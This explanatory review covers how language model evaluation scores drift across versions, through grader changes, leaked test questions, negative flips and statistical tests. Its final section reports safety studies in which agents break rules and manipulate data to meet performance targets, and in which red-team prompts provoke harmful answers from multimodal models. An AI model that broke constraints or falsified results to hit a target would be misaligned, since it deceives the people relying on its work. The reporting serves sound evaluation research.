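Many tests of language models now use another language model as the grader, because human graders are slow and expensive and an answer key cannot mark an essay. The grader usually runs on a vendor's servers too, and it can change in the same ways as the tested system. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) note in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a score can then change while every answer stays the same, and that nobody can tell from the score alone whether the new grader is more accurate or only biased in another direction.

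Researchers tested eight graders on four sets of answers that people had already judged. Newer releases were not reliably better. Accuracy did not improve significantly between any two successive releases of the MiniMax model from M2 to M2.7. Stronger graders were less biased, but the newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A majority vote of several runs barely helped, because the same model tends to make the same mistakes on each run. One small grader was right 46.3% of the time with a single vote and 48.2% with five.

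Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how scores change when a tester replaces a grader with its successor. They used three families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep, so they could be sure each version stayed fixed. Old and new versions scored the same research proposals from machine-learning conferences. The table gives the change in the average score, in standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the scores spread), and the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed. The last column gives how much that share exceeds the turnover when one version scored the proposals twice.

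| Grader update | Change in average | Top 30% that changed | Beyond a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Newer graders are evidently not always stricter, though some developers assume they are. A grader's average score can also hide the most important change. Gemma's average hardly moved, yet its new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one and could still list defects, but it no longer scored proposals differently because of them. The same update caused no such collapse on a set of programming answers, so testing a grader on one kind of material is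 a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

Hosted models show shifts of similar size. Zhang and Yang found GPT-5.5 to be 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the proposals. If an airline's grader marked answers out of ten with a standard deviation of two points, a shift of that size would lower the assistant's average by about 1.5 points even if the assistant had not changed. Five updates are too few to estimate the typical shift, but they show that a tester who changes graders between two dates cannot compare the scores directly.

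A fixed grader can also become unreliable. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a grader whose grades stop matching human judgement only because users start sending different kinds of cases. Correcting the grader's prompt for the new cases can then introduce errors on old ones.

Human graders' standards can shift too. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one idea in both rounds without telling them. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of ten, but a correlation-like measure of agreement between the two ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. The second round also included ideas that an AI system had selected to suit the researchers' earlier ratings. These seemed better than the first set, but the gain disappeared when Zhang and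 colleagues corrected for the change in the repeated idea's rating.

The title is too strong for the data, because the rise of 0.44 points was not statistically significant. The ratings were inconsistent, but the average change could be due to chance. Subtracting one noisy rating per person also makes a real improvement harder to detect. The study is better evidence for including a repeated item than for any particular trend in human standards.

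### When the test questions leak

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and published test questions often end up in it, sometimes with their answers. A later model may then do well on a question because it has seen it, a problem known as contamination. Say a model answers 70% of new questions correctly, but a fifth of the test has leaked and it gets 95% of those questions right. Its score is

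$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 95\% = 75\%$$

If test questions leak into a new version's training data, it can score 75% where the earlier version scored 70%, even though the two do equally well on questions they have not seen. This counts as drift because behaviour on the leaked questions has changed, but the gain is not evidence of improvement on other questions. A model with frozen weights cannot absorb leaked answers, so the problem arises when comparing versions or when a system can search the web during the test.

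Outside evaluators cannot easily find out what a model has seen. Zhang and Yang asked their graders to supply titles for the proposals and checked the replies. The older Qwen version recognised 12% of the proposals and the newer one 29%. The gap between the two versions' scores was 0.155 SD larger for recognised proposals than for the others, and shrank to 0.04 SD when both versions received the same facts about each proposal. This is consistent with leakage but does not prove it, because a capable model may reconstruct a title from the text, and the recognised proposals were also older and better rated. Asking a model whether it recognises an item is even less reliable. Gemma 3 answered that it recognised 36% of the proposals but could not demonstrate it.

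### Separating the causes

The easiest precaution is to keep the test itself unchanged. That means using a pinned grader or, better, an open-weight one run on the tester's own machines, since vendors eventually retire pinned versions. The grader's prompt, its settings and the software that parses its verdicts must also stay fixed. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not parse the grader's first reply, and it did not log how often this happened. The researchers could not tell afterwards how much of a large shift in the results came from that rule, and they recommend storing the raw replies.

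Evaluators can change graders safely if they store the tested system's answers. Suppose an airline's assistant scored 85 in March with an old grader and 79 in September with a new one. If the new grader gives the stored March answers 80, the change of grader accounts for five of the six points and the assistant for at most one, which may well be chance. If the old grader is still available, it should mark the September answers as well. A grader like Gemma 4, whose strictness depends on the quality of the work, can give different estimates of the assistant's change for good and bad answers.

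A tester who monitors a product continuously cannot rescore everything, but can rescore anchor items, a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current grader rescore an anchor at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these old answers, so if their scores move away from the human marks, the grader must have changed. In simulations with real model outputs, Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the grader. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five ordinary items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection took about 500 items because the new version was only slightly more lenient.

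Having too few anchors can delay the detection of a change in the grader or, worse, cause it to be mistaken for a change in the product. Li also simulated a grader that became much harsher, using 50 anchors and rescoring one after every twenty items. The method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistants' answers, because falling scores triggered the main alarm long before the anchors revealed the cause. Repeating a standard test at the 0.05 level after every new score also raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's test, which allows for constant checking.

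Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 calls on anchors before adopting a new grader, to find out what has changed. If most scores have collapsed onto one value, the tester should not use the new grader. If it ranks the answers differently, the tester has to rescore the old answers or keep the old grader. A numerical correction is enough only if the new grader is uniformly stricter or more lenient. Even then, the correction is rough. For GPT-5.5, it reduced disagreements about which proposals passed the threshold from 33% to 19%. The size of a shift measured on anchors can also be wrong. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 SD stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 SD stricter on the wider set, so the anchors should resemble the material the grader will mark.

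Evaluators can avoid leaked questions by using new ones. For their programming test, Chen and colleagues used the 50 latest easy problems from the practice site LeetCode, whose earliest public solutions dated from December 2022. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score on them does not necessarily mean the model has got worse. The simplest solution is to run the old model version on the new questions too, if the vendor still offers it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies the same idea more broadly. If the same models answer every set of questions, their results can be used to put all the sets on a common scale.

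Educational testing has a method for cases in which nobody can run every model on every question. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Evaluators can use anchor questions, whose difficulties are known, to measure a model's ability. If models with an ability of 1 get a new question right half the time, its difficulty is also 1, and a model with an ability of 2 should get it right 73% of the time. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses anchors this way to place newly generated questions on an existing scale. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate version on over 400 models. With 100 anchors per set of questions, they predicted the models' full scores to within two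 or three percentage points. To set up the scale, they needed results from dozens of models, and from about 100 models for one of their two collections, which is more than most customers have.

Anchor questions can leak like any others, and Habba and colleagues took theirs from public benchmarks. If models have seen the anchors in training, their estimated abilities will be too high, and new questions will look harder than they are. A tester therefore has to keep anchors unpublished and replace some periodically, running old and new anchors together for one round so that later results stay on the same scale.

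## Regression: what the old version got right and the new one gets wrong

If a tester keeps the questions, the answer key and the grader fixed, a change in the score comes from the system or from chance. But the score hides part of what an update did. A new version can score four points higher overall and still give wrong answers to dozens of questions that the old version got right. Customers who depend on those answers will experience the update as a loss. Software engineers call this kind of loss a regression. (Statisticians use the same word for fitting a formula to data, which is unrelated.)

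### Counting flips

A negative flip is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the opposite. Suppose the airline gives both versions of its assistant the same 1,000 questions, and the old version gets 800 right and the new one 840.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
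| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The gain of 40 is 100 positive flips minus 60 negative ones. Nobody could work this out from the two scores, because 40 positive flips and no negative ones would produce the same scores, as would 200 positive and 160 negative.

Researchers summarise the losses as a negative flip rate, but they divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure for image classifiers and divides by all items, which gives 60/1,000 = 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items that the old version got right, which gives 60/800 = 7.5%. The less accurate the old version was, the more the two rates differ. When Sheng and Lu compared two releases of the small model Mistral 7B, the newer one failed 248 of the 449 maths problems that the older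 one had solved. That is 55% of the older model's successes but only about 5% of the benchmark's 5,000 problems, and overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

A regression rate can be a share of all items or a share of the items the old version got right, and the two are easy to confuse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive models as graders of search results, counting a grade as correct if it exactly matched a human's. It reports that switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28% of the older model's correct judgements. But the loss must have been at least a third, because agreement with the human grades fell from 56% to 36% on one set of searches and from 60% to 39% on the other. The 28% makes sense as a share of all items, in which case GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the items GPT-4o Mini had got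 right.

Both rates tend to be lower when the new version makes few mistakes, so they are hard to compare across tasks. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides negative flips by the new version's errors. In the airline's case this gives 60/160, so 37.5% of the new version's mistakes are ones the old version did not make. Yan and colleagues compare the negative flip rate with the rate expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. In that case, the new version would get 16% of the questions the old version got right wrong, and 0.8 × 0.16 = 12.8% of all questions would be negative flips. The actual rate of 6% is a little under half of that.

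### Testing the net change

The airline also needs to know whether the gain of 40 is larger than chance would produce. The usual method for two scores on the same questions is a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt it to language models. It ignores the 840 questions on which the versions agree (740 both right, 100 both wrong), because they contain no information about which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each flip is like a coin toss that may go either way. With b negative flips and c positive ones, McNemar's statistic is

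$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-100)^2}{160} = 10$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level, and a value of 10 has a p-value of about 0.002. If the airline had only the two totals and treated them as results on separate sets of questions, the p-value would be about 0.02. Keeping the result for each question gives the tester much stronger evidence of an improvement.

Kübler and colleagues tested this on compressed copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, using 25,282 benchmark items. One copy, which stored intermediate results less precisely, had flips in either direction on 9.0% of items and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a small but statistically significant loss (p-value about 0.00002). Another copy had almost as many flips (8.7%) but no measurable loss. The number of flips is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become worse overall.

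McNemar's test has the opposite weakness. If 100 customers' questions go from right answers to wrong ones and 100 go from wrong to right, its statistic is zero, because it tests only for a change in average accuracy. Whether 60 lost answers are acceptable depends on which answers they are, and losing a refusal of a dangerous request may matter more than any number of gains elsewhere.

### Flips in a model that has not changed

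Negative flips also occur when nothing has changed. If a model answers each item correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it gets an item right in one run and wrong in the next is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. On a 1,000-question test, that produces about 90 apparent regressions, offset by about 90 apparent improvements.

In general, if the model gets item i right with probability p_i, the expected rate between two runs is

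$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

The overall score does not determine how many answers flip between runs of the same model. A model that always gets the same 900 questions right and the other 100 wrong scores 90% but has no flips, so the tester has to measure the background rate by running the old version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this step as a "null test" on two samples from the same model. If an update produces negative flips on 12% of items and a rerun of the old version produces them on 9%, most of the 12% is not evidence of a change.

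The background flip rate can be low. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero with the same command, 1.3% of the scores flipped, about half in each direction. Serving the model with different software or hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Small flip rates after minor updates are therefore hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues report a negative flip rate of 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash when the models graded search results with a simple prompt. They ran each Gemini Flash model three times and found that the total score barely moved, but they don't give the number of flips between those runs, so the 2.3% can't be compared with a background rate.

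### Repeated sampling and the Reliable Change Index

The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and compare success rates. An item that the old version got right in ten runs out of ten and the new one in two out of ten has almost certainly regressed. For less clear cases, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrows the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where Jacobson and Truax introduced it in 1991 to judge whether an individual patient's change exceeds measurement error. For item i,

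$$RCI_i = \frac{p_{i,\text{new}} - p_{i,\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SEM_{\text{old}}^2 + SEM_{\text{new}}^2}$$

where p is the item's success rate and SEM is a version's typical measurement error. To estimate that error, Cacioli splits the runs of each item in half many times and checks how closely the two halves agree. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

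Cacioli put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small open models, ten times per model. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. By the index, 15.3% of the items had improved, 12.7% had deteriorated and 72% showed no reliable change, so the gain was a surplus of 52 items left over from 560 changes. The losses also fell unevenly across subjects. Qwen 3 did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law, and Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 in every subject except physics. A law firm that switched to Qwen 3 because of its higher average could have ended up with a worse assistant. (The paper's counts for Llama conflict, with 426 changed items in one place and 591 in another, so the Qwen counts are the safer ones.)

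The index probably flags too many items, however. It uses one average measurement error for every item in a pair, and the many items that a model always gets right or always gets wrong lower that average. For the Llama pair, a difference of two right answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. But an unchanged item that a model gets right half the time will differ by at least two between two sets of ten runs in about 50% of cases, while a test at the 0.05 level should raise a false alarm in 5%. Cacioli thinks the common error is conservative, because a check with separate errors for different levels of difficulty found even more change, but this calculation suggests that it flags too many items of middling difficulty.

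A tester can avoid the problem by calculating each item's error from its own runs. If an item falls from nine right answers out of ten to six, Cacioli's common error for the Llama pair, 0.085, gives an index of −3.5, a clear deterioration. The item's own error, about 0.18, gives −1.65, which is compatible with chance. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% on a single question with reasonable certainty takes about 60 runs of each version. Even then, testing 1,000 unchanged questions at the 0.05 level should produce about 50 false alarms unless the tester corrects for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after this correction.

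Repeated sampling is practical for a short list of questions that the system must get right. For a large benchmark, a few runs per item are enough to estimate how much of the flipping between right and wrong answers is due to chance, but not to verify that the system reliably gets each item right.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the airline wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. If each version answers its own set of n independent questions, the number it needs is

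$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.87 \times 0.13\,]}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770$$

per version. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the loss to be detected roughly quadruples the number, because the difference in the denominator is squared.

Testing both versions on the same questions can considerably reduce the number needed. Some questions are hard for any model, and with separate sets one version may get more of them by chance. With a shared set, this difference cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision "free", since it requires only keeping the results for each question. The size of the gain depends on f, the share of questions that flip in either direction. The expression in square brackets becomes f − 0.03², with the following results.

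| Share that flips | Negative flips | Positive flips | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | about 430 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | about 860 |
| 20.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% | about 1,770 |

In the last row, the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, so pairing saves nothing. The airline cannot know f before the test, but a trial run with a few hundred questions would give a usable estimate.

Asking each question more than once also helps, up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise in a model's answers from noise in the choice of questions, and repetition reduces only the first. Wang estimates that on a test the size of HumanEval, a popular programming test with 164 problems, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points for unpaired comparisons, 8 points for paired ones, and 2 to 4 points for paired ones with averaged answers. In an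 example of Miller's in which difficulty is evenly spread, asking every question twice reduces the variance of a score by a third and asking four times reduces it by half, but no number of repetitions reduces it by more than two thirds.

The kind of noise that matters depends on the claim. An airline that cares only about 40 particular fare rules just needs to run the same 40 questions repeatedly, because it isn't generalizing to other questions. To make a claim about next month's passengers, it needs more questions, and they must be independent. In a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Such a test is about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

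Kübler and colleagues also suggest leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, since they make the test more expensive to run and add no information about the net change. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never varied. Without those questions, the test still caught 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed copies. Omitting them is sensible for measuring average accuracy but riskier for a customer looking for regressions, because people have learned to rely on the old version for the questions it always got right, and 11% to 14% of the flips were among the omitted questions.

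### Training new versions to keep old answers

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips. Yan and colleagues began with photo software, whose users notice when a new version mislabels pictures that the old one labelled correctly, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. They found that a developer can cause flips just by training the same model twice. Two copies of an image classifier, trained from different random starting values, both scored 78.3%, but on 10.4% of the images only one of them was right. If each copy was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would produce 5.2% negative flips and no gain in accuracy. These flips do not average out over repeated runs, as sampling noise does, because training has fixed each copy's answers.

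Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language tasks. They retrained the language model BERT, changing only the random seed, and got negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of items across four tasks. A larger BERT was 0.35 percentage points more accurate at recognising duplicate questions but had negative flips on 2.8% of items, eight times the gain in accuracy.

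The main remedy is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an older one's outputs. Plain distillation copies the old model's mistakes as well as its successes, so Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to the examples the old model got right. On a large set of photographs, this cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the error rate almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of several models cut them further, to 1.7%, but took about fifteen times as many parameters. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, distillation removed about a third of the negative flips on average. Averaging worked better when old and new models were of the same type and worse when the new one was larger.

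Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended the idea to models that write text. They assume that a company adapts a general model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and must train a new adapter whenever the general model changes. MUSCLE starts from the new adapter and trains it further on the same task. At each token, it checks whether the adapter under training predicts the right next token. If it does, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the ordinary new version. If it doesn't, training pulls them towards those of the old version. The quantity that training minimises is

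$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m_i\,KL(\text{old}_i \,\|\, C_i) + (1-m_i)\,KL(\text{new}_i \,\|\, C_i)\Big]$$

where C_i is the adapter's probability distribution at token i, m_i is 1 if its prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two distributions are.

The method worked best between versions of similar ability. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it cut negative flips on a multiple-choice test of everyday understanding by 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1% of all items. It also raised the new version's accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, so part of the cut reflects fewer mistakes overall. Negative flips fell from 38% of the new version's errors before the extra training to 30% after it, so the method did improve compatibility, but by less than the 40% cut suggests.

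The benefit mostly shrank when the versions differed more. On the same test, an update of Microsoft's small model Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 produced slightly more negative flips with MUSCLE than without it. On school mathematics, the extra training lowered the accuracy of Phi 1's successor by three points. Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the method could pass on an old model's biases, a risk they did not test.

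Other papers study different kinds of update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that gain new categories, which can make them misclassify images they used to get right. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the flips caused by replacing the search component that finds passages for a language model, and tests whether keeping some of the old component's results reduces them. Compatibility training requires access to the weights and usually to both versions' probabilities, so it is available to vendors and companies that run their own models. A customer who rents a model can only ask whether the vendor has used it.

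### Predicting which answers will be lost

To find out what causes regressions, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of successive Gemini models on thousands of them. With a simple prompt, the most common fault, in 31% of cases, was that the newer model gave too much weight to one keyword or detail. With a more elaborate prompt that made the model score a list of questions first, the newer model reasoned soundly in 18% of regressions but gave a final score that contradicted its reasoning. These shares are rough, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was itself one of the models under study and the researchers checked only 50 of its diagnoses by hand. They still suggest that the same update breaks different things depending on the customer's prompt.

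Sheng and Lu tried to predict individual flips while a system is in use. They studied five updates to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model answered every item once at temperature zero.

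The warning signs tested fall into two groups. Three use a single version: its confidence in its answer, the margin between its two most probable options, and how widely it spreads its attention over the question. The others compare the two versions on the same input. One measures the difference between their probabilities for the answer options. Likelihood drift measures how much more probable a given answer is under one version than the other, and a related signal compares their probabilities for every likely token at each step of the answer. The last measures how far the model's internal representation of the text has moved between versions.

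Sheng and Lu judged each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen item that stayed right. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the new version's confidence takes little compute, they asked how much each other signal added to it. The table shows the range across the five updates, with likelihood drift on the new version's answers as the example.

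| Benchmark | Items | Old successes lost | AUROC of confidence | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3,000 | 25–29% | 0.82–0.85 | not applicable |
| GPQA | 448 | 29–47% | 0.65–0.74 | not applicable |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3–24% | 0.62–0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 5–55% | 0.57–0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 10–25% | 0.42–0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
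| MBPP | 500 | 10–14% | 0.62–0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

No signal was best everywhere. Confidence did well on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough on the easier mathematics. Likelihood drift and the token comparison improved the prediction for three of the five updates on MATH and helped most often on programming, although likelihood drift made the prediction clearly worse for one Mistral update on HumanEval. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. The difference in answer options identified multiple-choice flips almost perfectly, but this is nearly true by definition, because any change to a correct choice is a flip.

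Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence captures most of the risk in a multiple-choice answer because the answer is a single decision. They suggest that comparing the versions along the whole text helps with programs because a program can be fluent, with high confidence throughout, and still fail because of one line. This is plausible, but the programming results rest on few cases, with only 10 to 17 negative flips per update on HumanEval. Each model was also run only once, so some of the flips are items where the model was close to even between outcomes and the slightest disturbance would change the result, and confidence is bound to be a good way to find those items.

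How hard the old version found a question only partly predicts whether the answer flips. The old version's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, but on HumanEval the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, sometimes worse than guessing.

These results also assume that someone knows which of the old version's answers were right, which nobody does in daily use. When Sheng and Lu dropped that assumption, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because a model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong. The AUROC of likelihood drift fell less in some cases, such as from 0.74 to 0.72 for the Llama 3.1 update on MBPP.

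A company could use such a signal to send the riskiest requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this on three updates, sending back at most 10% of requests. Choosing that 10% at random would catch about 10% of the flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught by confidence | Flips caught by comparing versions | Accuracy change when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
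| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma case showed a clear gain, a net three problems out of 164. The fallback repaired five negative flips but lost two answers that only the new version got right. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose them in advance would probably do worse.

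Returning to an old version also causes negative flips, because it loses answers that only the new version got right. If the airline sent every question back to its old assistant, it would recover 60 correct answers and lose 100. In the grading experiments by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost correct grades on 6.7% of items, and moving back lost them on 21.8%. A selective fallback reduces these losses only if the signal used to choose between versions is reliable. The comparisons that worked best on code need both models' internal probabilities for every request, which vendors of closed models generally don't provide. The old version also has to stay in service.

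## Whether safety results carry over to the next release

After an update, an AI system can stop refusing dangerous requests that it used to refuse. Assessors who have found one version acceptably safe would save a lot of work by assuming that the next is at least as safe. That assumption has some basis, because developers work on safety between versions. Several groups have checked it by running identical tests on successive versions of the same products.

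### Agents under pressure to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios that tempt an AI agent to break a legal, ethical or safety rule to meet a performance target. In one of them, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify, so an honest agent would report the shortfall. Each scenario comes in two wordings, one that demands the result and one that only stresses its importance, so a full test takes 80 runs. Four AI models score each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as a violation.

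The researchers tested current models from nine product families and a 2025 predecessor of each. The table gives the share of runs with a violation.

| Product family | Versions | Old | New | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
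| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Violations fell in five families and rose in four. On average they rose by 1.3 points, so the newer models as a group were about as safe as the older ones, but individual products changed a lot in both directions.

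To calculate the intervals, Li and colleagues drew 40 scenarios at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated both versions' rates. They did this 10,000 times. Only the intervals for Grok and GPT exclude zero, and both models' rates rose. With nine comparisons, one could look significant by chance. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that Grok's rise would easily remain significant after a correction for this and that GPT's would be borderline.

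GPT's rise also depends slightly on which judges are counted. GPT-5.5 was one of the four judges, and Li and colleagues sensibly excluded its scores for its own runs. Including them would have changed three of its 80 runs from violations to passes and cut the rise to about 11 points.

The average severity score for violations fell clearly for GLM (from 1.96 to 0.92), MiniMax and Gemini, and rose clearly only for Grok. The same runs showed two clear regressions and no clear improvement by the previous measure. Anyone who claims that a model family became safer has to choose between these measures, preferably before seeing the results.

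There are other reasons for caution. No human checked the scores, although at least three of the four judges agreed on 96.5% of the current models' runs. Each model did each task only once per wording, so the study doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. Some pairs also skip versions (GPT-5.4 in the GPT pair and Opus 4.6 in the Claude pair), so the changes between those models span more than one update. Results on one scenario are also a poor guide to results on a similar one. The current models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal with nearly the same tools.

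### Harmful answers and insecure code

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested two generations of four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They gave each model the same 726 prompts, which 26 professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. Half the prompts included an image and the rest were text only. Human raters made 82,256 judgements. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

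| Older to newer model | All prompts | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19 to 27 | 9 to 27 | 30 to 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9 to 19 | 5 to 19 | 12 to 20 |
| Pixtral 12B to Large | 62 to 55 | 61 to 50 | 63 to 60 |
| Qwen VL Plus to Omni | 39 to 34 | 47 to 35 | 31 to 33 |

Someone who tested only text prompts would have concluded that GPT had become slightly safer, while the success rate of prompts with images tripled. For Qwen, the text-only result points to a slight worsening and the overall result to an improvement. (The running text of the paper gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the table agrees with the overall changes that the paper reports.)

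Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and twelve rated the newer ones', so differences between the two panels may explain part of each change. But a stricter second panel would tend to make all four successors look worse, and two of them looked better. The contrast between families is therefore more trustworthy than the exact change in any one family.

The newer GPT and Claude models also refused far fewer requests outright. Ford and colleagues count a refusal as harmless, so a model that answers more questions has more chances to produce a harmful answer. Some users will prefer such a model, but an assessor who relied on the old version's refusals has lost a safeguard.

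Programs that language models write can be tested without a rater. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) studied 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases in each family. Each model attempted each of 119 programming tasks 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs. One test checked whether each program worked, and another checked whether it had a particular security weakness.

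In every family, the newest flagship model produced working, secure code more often than the first one did. Google's rate rose from about 38% of attempts to 66%. The share of its attempts that produced working but insecure code barely changed, from about 31% to 28%, because the newer model wrote many more programs that worked. A company that uses every working program would care most about the insecure share of working programs, which fell from about 44% to 30%.

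Security improved less reliably from one release to the next than over the whole sequence. For OpenAI's flagships, the share of attempts that produced working but insecure code fell from about 30% to 10%, then rose to 13%. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared each release with the first rather than the previous one, so it is unclear whether the rise is more than chance. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that the study examined closely.

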